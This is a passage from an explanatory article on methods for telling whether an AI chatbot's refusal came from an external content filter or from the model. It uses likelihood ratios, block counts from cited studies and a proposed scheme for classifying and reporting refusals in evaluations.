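| Both, if every fast refusal has fixed wording | 80 | 20 | 4 |

In the last row, the wording adds nothing once the speed is known. The odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. In general, the ratio for two signs A and B together is

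LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A)

and the second factor can be close to 1.

Many of the signs in the earlier sections share a cause. Because a canned message is stored text, it repeats word for word, ignores the details of the request and offers no tailored substitute. An outsider who multiplies the ratios for these three features counts the same fact three times. On DeepSeek's site, the filter's error code and the vanishing answer also counted as only one sign, because the page removed the text in response to the code. A cautious approach is to group the signs by cause and use only the strongest from each group. A developer with labelled refusals can do better by counting how often the signs occur together, as in the table.

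Evidence can also lower the odds of a filter block. Suppose a private copy of the model refuses in exactly the same sentence, and that this is 30 times as likely if the model wrote the original refusal as if a filter did. The odds fall from 12 to 12/30, or 0.4, which is a probability of 29%. They should fall further, because fixed wording is weak evidence of a filter once we know the model uses the same stock sentence.

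### Where the odds start

Prior odds of 1:1 are convenient for an example but can be badly wrong for a particular model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts to each of six models through their companies' APIs, and used stop reasons and error codes to separate filter blocks from refusals the model wrote. The last column of the table below applies the illustrative ratio of 12 to each model's counts.

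| Model | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Prior odds of a block | Probability of a block after a ratio of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 794 | 790 | 1 to 1 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 146 | 1,029 | 1 to 7 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 1,344 | 1 to 33 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 | 928 | 1 to 49 | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1,990 | 1 to 1,990 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1,599 | At most about 1 to 530 | At most about 2% |

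(For GPT-5 mini, the limit is the highest block rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no blocks.) The same short, quick refusal is therefore good evidence of a filter on Opus 5 but almost no evidence of one on Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic makes both. The ratio of 12 would differ between models, so the last column shows only the effect of the prior.

The subject of the request also changes the prior. On StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests, classifiers stopped 16.3% of the prompts to Opus 5 and the model refused 80.8%, so the odds of a classifier block rather than a model refusal were about 1 to 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the figures were 17.4% and 6.2%, so the odds were almost 3 to 1. The model was probably better than the classifiers at recognising that the second set was harmless.

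Benchmarks contain many sensitive prompts, so the prior odds may be different for ordinary conversations. An outsider with no counts for the service can try several priors. A likelihood ratio of 12 gives a probability of 55% if the prior odds are 1 to 10, and 99% if they are 10 to 1. If the conclusion changes within the plausible range of priors, the evidence is inconclusive.

Jordan's counts help with the earlier disagreement over whether the model's own refusals carry Anthropic's stop reason "refusal". They show that a refusal from Opus 5 can arrive without this label. Jordan's method counted responses with the label as blocks, and that left 790 refusals that Opus 5 had written. Some of the 794 blocks could still be refusals that the model wrote. Jordan's claim that these requests "never reached the model" is too strong, because the count includes blocks that came during generation.

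### How the six kinds of evidence compare

The table ranks the evidence by how well it identifies the source of a single refusal when an outsider collects it carefully.

| Rank and evidence | What it can establish | What imitates it | Who can collect it | When it goes out of date | Basis for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels in the API response | That a filter acted, and sometimes on what subject | Errors caused by earlier traffic; labels altered by other software | Developers, and app users who can read the traffic | When the provider revises its labels, often within months | Argument: the provider knows which component acted |
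| 2. An answer that appears and is then replaced | That an output filter acted | A retry after a lost connection | Anyone who watches or records the screen | When the service starts checking text before sending it | Measurement, on Chinese services in March 2025 |
| 3. The same model in another deployment | That something besides the weights causes the refusal | A system prompt, web search or a different model version | Developers, and anyone who can run open weights | With each new model or filter | Mostly argument, with one case that OpenAI confirmed |
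| 4. Fit with the conversation | That a language model wrote the refusal | A fallback model, or a model that writes refusals for a filter | Any user | Slowly, unless the service changes how it shows blocks | Argument, with measurements of how often models offer substitutes |
| 5. Fixed wording | That the refusal is probably stored text | Stock refusals from training, an operator's script or a low temperature | Any user who can repeat the request | When the company rewrites the message or retrains the model | Argument, with measurements of how models word refusals |
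| 6. Response timing | That the model had too little time to write the text | Short refusals, caching and server load | Any user, though more accurately through an API | Within hours, as load changes | Argument: most measurements compare refusals with answers |

The measurements come from different services and different kinds of request, so they don't establish the full ranking. The first two kinds of evidence fairly clearly rank above the rest, but the order of fit, wording and timing could easily differ on a particular service. For instance, a refusal that offers to write a message to the user's neighbour is much better evidence than a fixed sentence, but most refusals offer nothing so specific.

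Even labels can mislead if the provider names them badly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) records that DeepSeek's error for risky content had the type "invalid_request_error", although the requests were correctly formatted. A program that sorted errors by type alone would have counted these blocks as the tester's mistakes. The paper also records that GPT-5 returned an error about limiting access "for safety reasons" that didn't appear in OpenAI's API documentation.

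An empty response is especially hard to interpret. In preliminary tests for *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models mostly refused by returning nothing, and the smaller one failed on over 90% of the items. *GMP* attributes this to the models' safety training, but another study, described earlier, traced errors from a gpt-oss model to a filter at the host. Without a stop reason or a token count, an empty response could result from safety training, a host's filter or a technical fault.

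Fixed wording would rank much higher as evidence for someone who already knew the service's canned message, because an exact match would then be close to proof. The people who run a filter know the full list of its messages, which outsiders seldom have.

### A test in which the source was known

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran both the filter and the models, so they could count the refusals from each. They put WildGuard, a text-only input filter, in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

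When WildGuard blocked a request, the software returned a fixed sentence and never called the model. The researchers counted blocks by looking for that exact sentence. A separate language model then judged which of the remaining replies were refusals. They divided the number of blocks by the total number of refusals to get the filter's share:

| What the filter read | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share of refusals |
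|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

All three settings used the same filter, models, requests and judge, so they would have the same description in a results table. They differed only in the text that the filter read. When the researchers collected the data for the two text settings again, they got almost the same counts.

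The last setting can occur in an evaluation but not in a real service, where an attacker doesn't give the filter an undisguised copy of the request. The test software in an evaluation has both versions and may pass the undisguised one to the filter, which makes the filter look far more effective than it would be in use.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two filters in front of InternVL3 with the requests in images. One filter read both text and images, and the other read only text. The judge counted 100 of 100 replies as refusals with the first filter and 91 of 100 with the second. The first filter had produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but with the text-only filter, InternVL3 had written all 91 itself. Someone who saw only the totals would think the filters were almost equally good.

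The researchers required exact matches because a search for similar sentences would have counted some of the models' own refusals as blocks. Outsiders who don't know the stored sentence can't count blocks this way and have to infer which refusals came from the filter. In Hackett and Garraghan's experiments, combined HTTP, wording and timing signals separated filter blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed blocks and false alarms) of 98%.

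### What a block hides

When a filter blocks an input, outsiders can't see what the model would have done. Even strong evidence that the filter caused the refusal may therefore be no help in judging whether the model would have refused on its own.

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 plainly worded harmful requests with and without an external filter, WildGuard. The filter blocked all 100, whichever model was behind it. Without the filter, InternVL3 refused 96 of the requests and Pixtral refused 14. An outsider testing only the filtered systems would have seen 100 canned refusals from each, and could have correctly attributed all 200 to the filter without learning that InternVL3 was far more cautious than Pixtral.

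The filter's share of refusals also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. WildGuard accounted for all the refusals with both InternVL3 and Pixtral, but it reduced harmful replies from 5% to 0% in front of InternVL3 and from 45% to 0% in front of Pixtral.

Masking can make a model appear to change when only the filter has changed. In one test with disguised requests, WildGuard blocked 28 and passed 72 to InternVL3, which refused 34. When WildGuard read the plain versions, it passed only two requests, and InternVL3 refused about one. InternVL3 refused fewer requests because it received fewer, not because it had become more permissive.

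A useful measure is the number of model refusals divided by the number of requests that reached the model, which is 34/72, or 47%, in the first case. The model's refusal rate on the whole set could be higher, because the filter may have removed the requests that the model was most likely to refuse.

If a tester sends n requests once each, and input filters block b of them while the model refuses m, the share that the model would have refused on its own lies between

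m/n and (m + b)/n

The lower limit assumes that the model would have answered every blocked request, and the upper limit assumes that it would have refused them all. If every block in Jordan's data is treated as hiding the model's decision, the limits for Opus 5 are 790/7,664 (10.3%) and 1,584/7,664 (20.7%). GPT-5 mini had no blocks and refused 20.9% of requests. A tester who counted blocks as refusals would find the two models about equally cautious, although Opus 5 itself wrote only about half as many refusals as GPT-5 mini.

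For the plain requests to InternVL3 and Pixtral, the limits are 0% and 100%, and only a test without the filter can narrow them.

An external filter can hide a model's abilities as well as its caution. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes a benchmark whose questions are hidden in stories. A content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, and another attempt failed in transmission. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. If the benchmark had counted each block as a wrong answer, Fable 5.1's overall score would have been about 2%.

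Those 14 attempts are the few that the filter let through, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 would have done equally well on the rest. But they included several of the hardest questions, so the filter probably didn't let through only easy ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such trouble with the filter, so a ranking that counted blocks as failures could have placed it above Fable 5.1 for reasons unrelated to ability.

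### What a careful report should contain

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they report how strongly a trace links a suspect to a crime. A project group of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes drafted a guideline for these reports. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's web page *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), it suggests a standard approach in which examiners compare stated hypotheses and express the value of their findings with likelihood ratios. A report on refusals can also give a likelihood ratio, separately from the prior odds, so that readers who think filter blocks are rarer on a service than the tester assumed can work out their own result.

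The report should first state whether its claim is about where the refusals came from ("Filters caused 60% of the refusals") or what the model would do ("The model is cautious about biology"). The second kind of claim needs evidence from requests that reached the model.

It should then assign every response to one class:

| Class | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Answer | The reply does what the user asked |
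| Partial answer | The model declines part of the request, or objects and then helps |
| Model refusal | Refusal text that fits the request, or a label for the model's own refusals |
| Filter block | A reliable filter label, or a recorded deletion followed by a canned message |
| Technical failure | A timeout, a usage limit or a malformed request |
| Undetermined | Anything that the evidence doesn't settle |

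Technical failures need their own category because they are easily mistaken for refusals. In the first round of *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 103 of the 166 refusals recorded for GPT-4.1 were due to length. *EnigmaForge* counts content blocks, transmission failures and invalid answers separately, which shows that a filter did not cause GPT-6 Astra's 50 missing answers.

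Partial answers are also common enough to cause counting errors. Zhang and colleagues used one judge for harm and another for refusal, and 259 of 5,000 responses were labeled both harmful and refusals, such as replies that declined and then partly complied. When the researchers subtracted both groups from the total to find how many replies were neither, the result was negative in 4 of 20 tests, so they had to count each combination directly.

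The undetermined class is for responses that could plausibly have come from either source, such as a short stock refusal in an app with no label. Similarly, *PL-Guard* (2026) grades replies as compliance, partial refusal, refusal or "unclear". Its "unclear" grade is for uncertainty about whether a reply is a refusal at all, but uncertainty about the source also deserves its own category.

Testers should set the threshold before they look at the results. They might require a probability of at least 90% before attributing a refusal to either source. In the example at the start of this section, the refusal would then count as a filter block if the signs were independent (92%), and as undetermined if they had a common cause (80%).

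Undetermined cases should also stay in the totals. If a tester attributes 50 of 100 refusals to filters and 30 to the model, and can't decide about 20, the filters' share is between 50% and 70%. Dropping the 20 would give 50/80, or 62.5%, which looks more precise but is correct only if the unclear cases divide the same way as the clear ones. They probably don't, because a model's short stock refusals are much harder to identify than its long, specific ones.

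How a study counts unclear replies can change its result substantially. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused, sent each one four more times, and counted how many got both refusals and answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 1.9% under the main rule, but it ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% depending on how the analysis handled replies on which the two judges disagreed.

Empty responses need an explicit rule for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues counted them as refusals. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise harmful jokes, distinguishes model refusals from API blocks, then scores blocked or empty responses as if the model had labelled the joke harmful. This hardly affected its results because these cases made up well under 1% of the samples. The same rule would have determined most of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of Zhang and colleagues'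 tests, where the API returned nothing for 82–93% of the prompts.

A report that sorts replies with an automatic rule should include the rule's error rate. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) does this well for a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The researchers read all 67 replies that the rule had flagged in one data set, without seeing which model each came from, and confirmed 63 as refusals, a precision of 94% (interval 85% to 98%). All 54 matches at the start of a reply were real refusals, and the four errors were all phrases in the middle of a longer answer.

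Precision doesn't measure how many refusals a rule misses, so someone should also read a sample of the replies it didn't flag. In Jordan's data, a search for refusal phrases at the start of each reply gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often began with such a phrase and then answered. The search gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model tended to open its refusals conversationally. A rule's error rate on one model may therefore not hold for another.

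Finally, the report needs to include the deployment, the exact model version, the settings, the date, whether search was on, and the raw responses with their labels and times, so that someone can repeat the test or see why the result has changed. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of their tests on different days with the same configuration, and the share of harmful replies differed by up to 10 percentage points. They couldn't repeat some others because Google had withdrawn the model. Of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment, only GPT-5 mini had a fixed version, so the same request to any of the others may now reach a different model.
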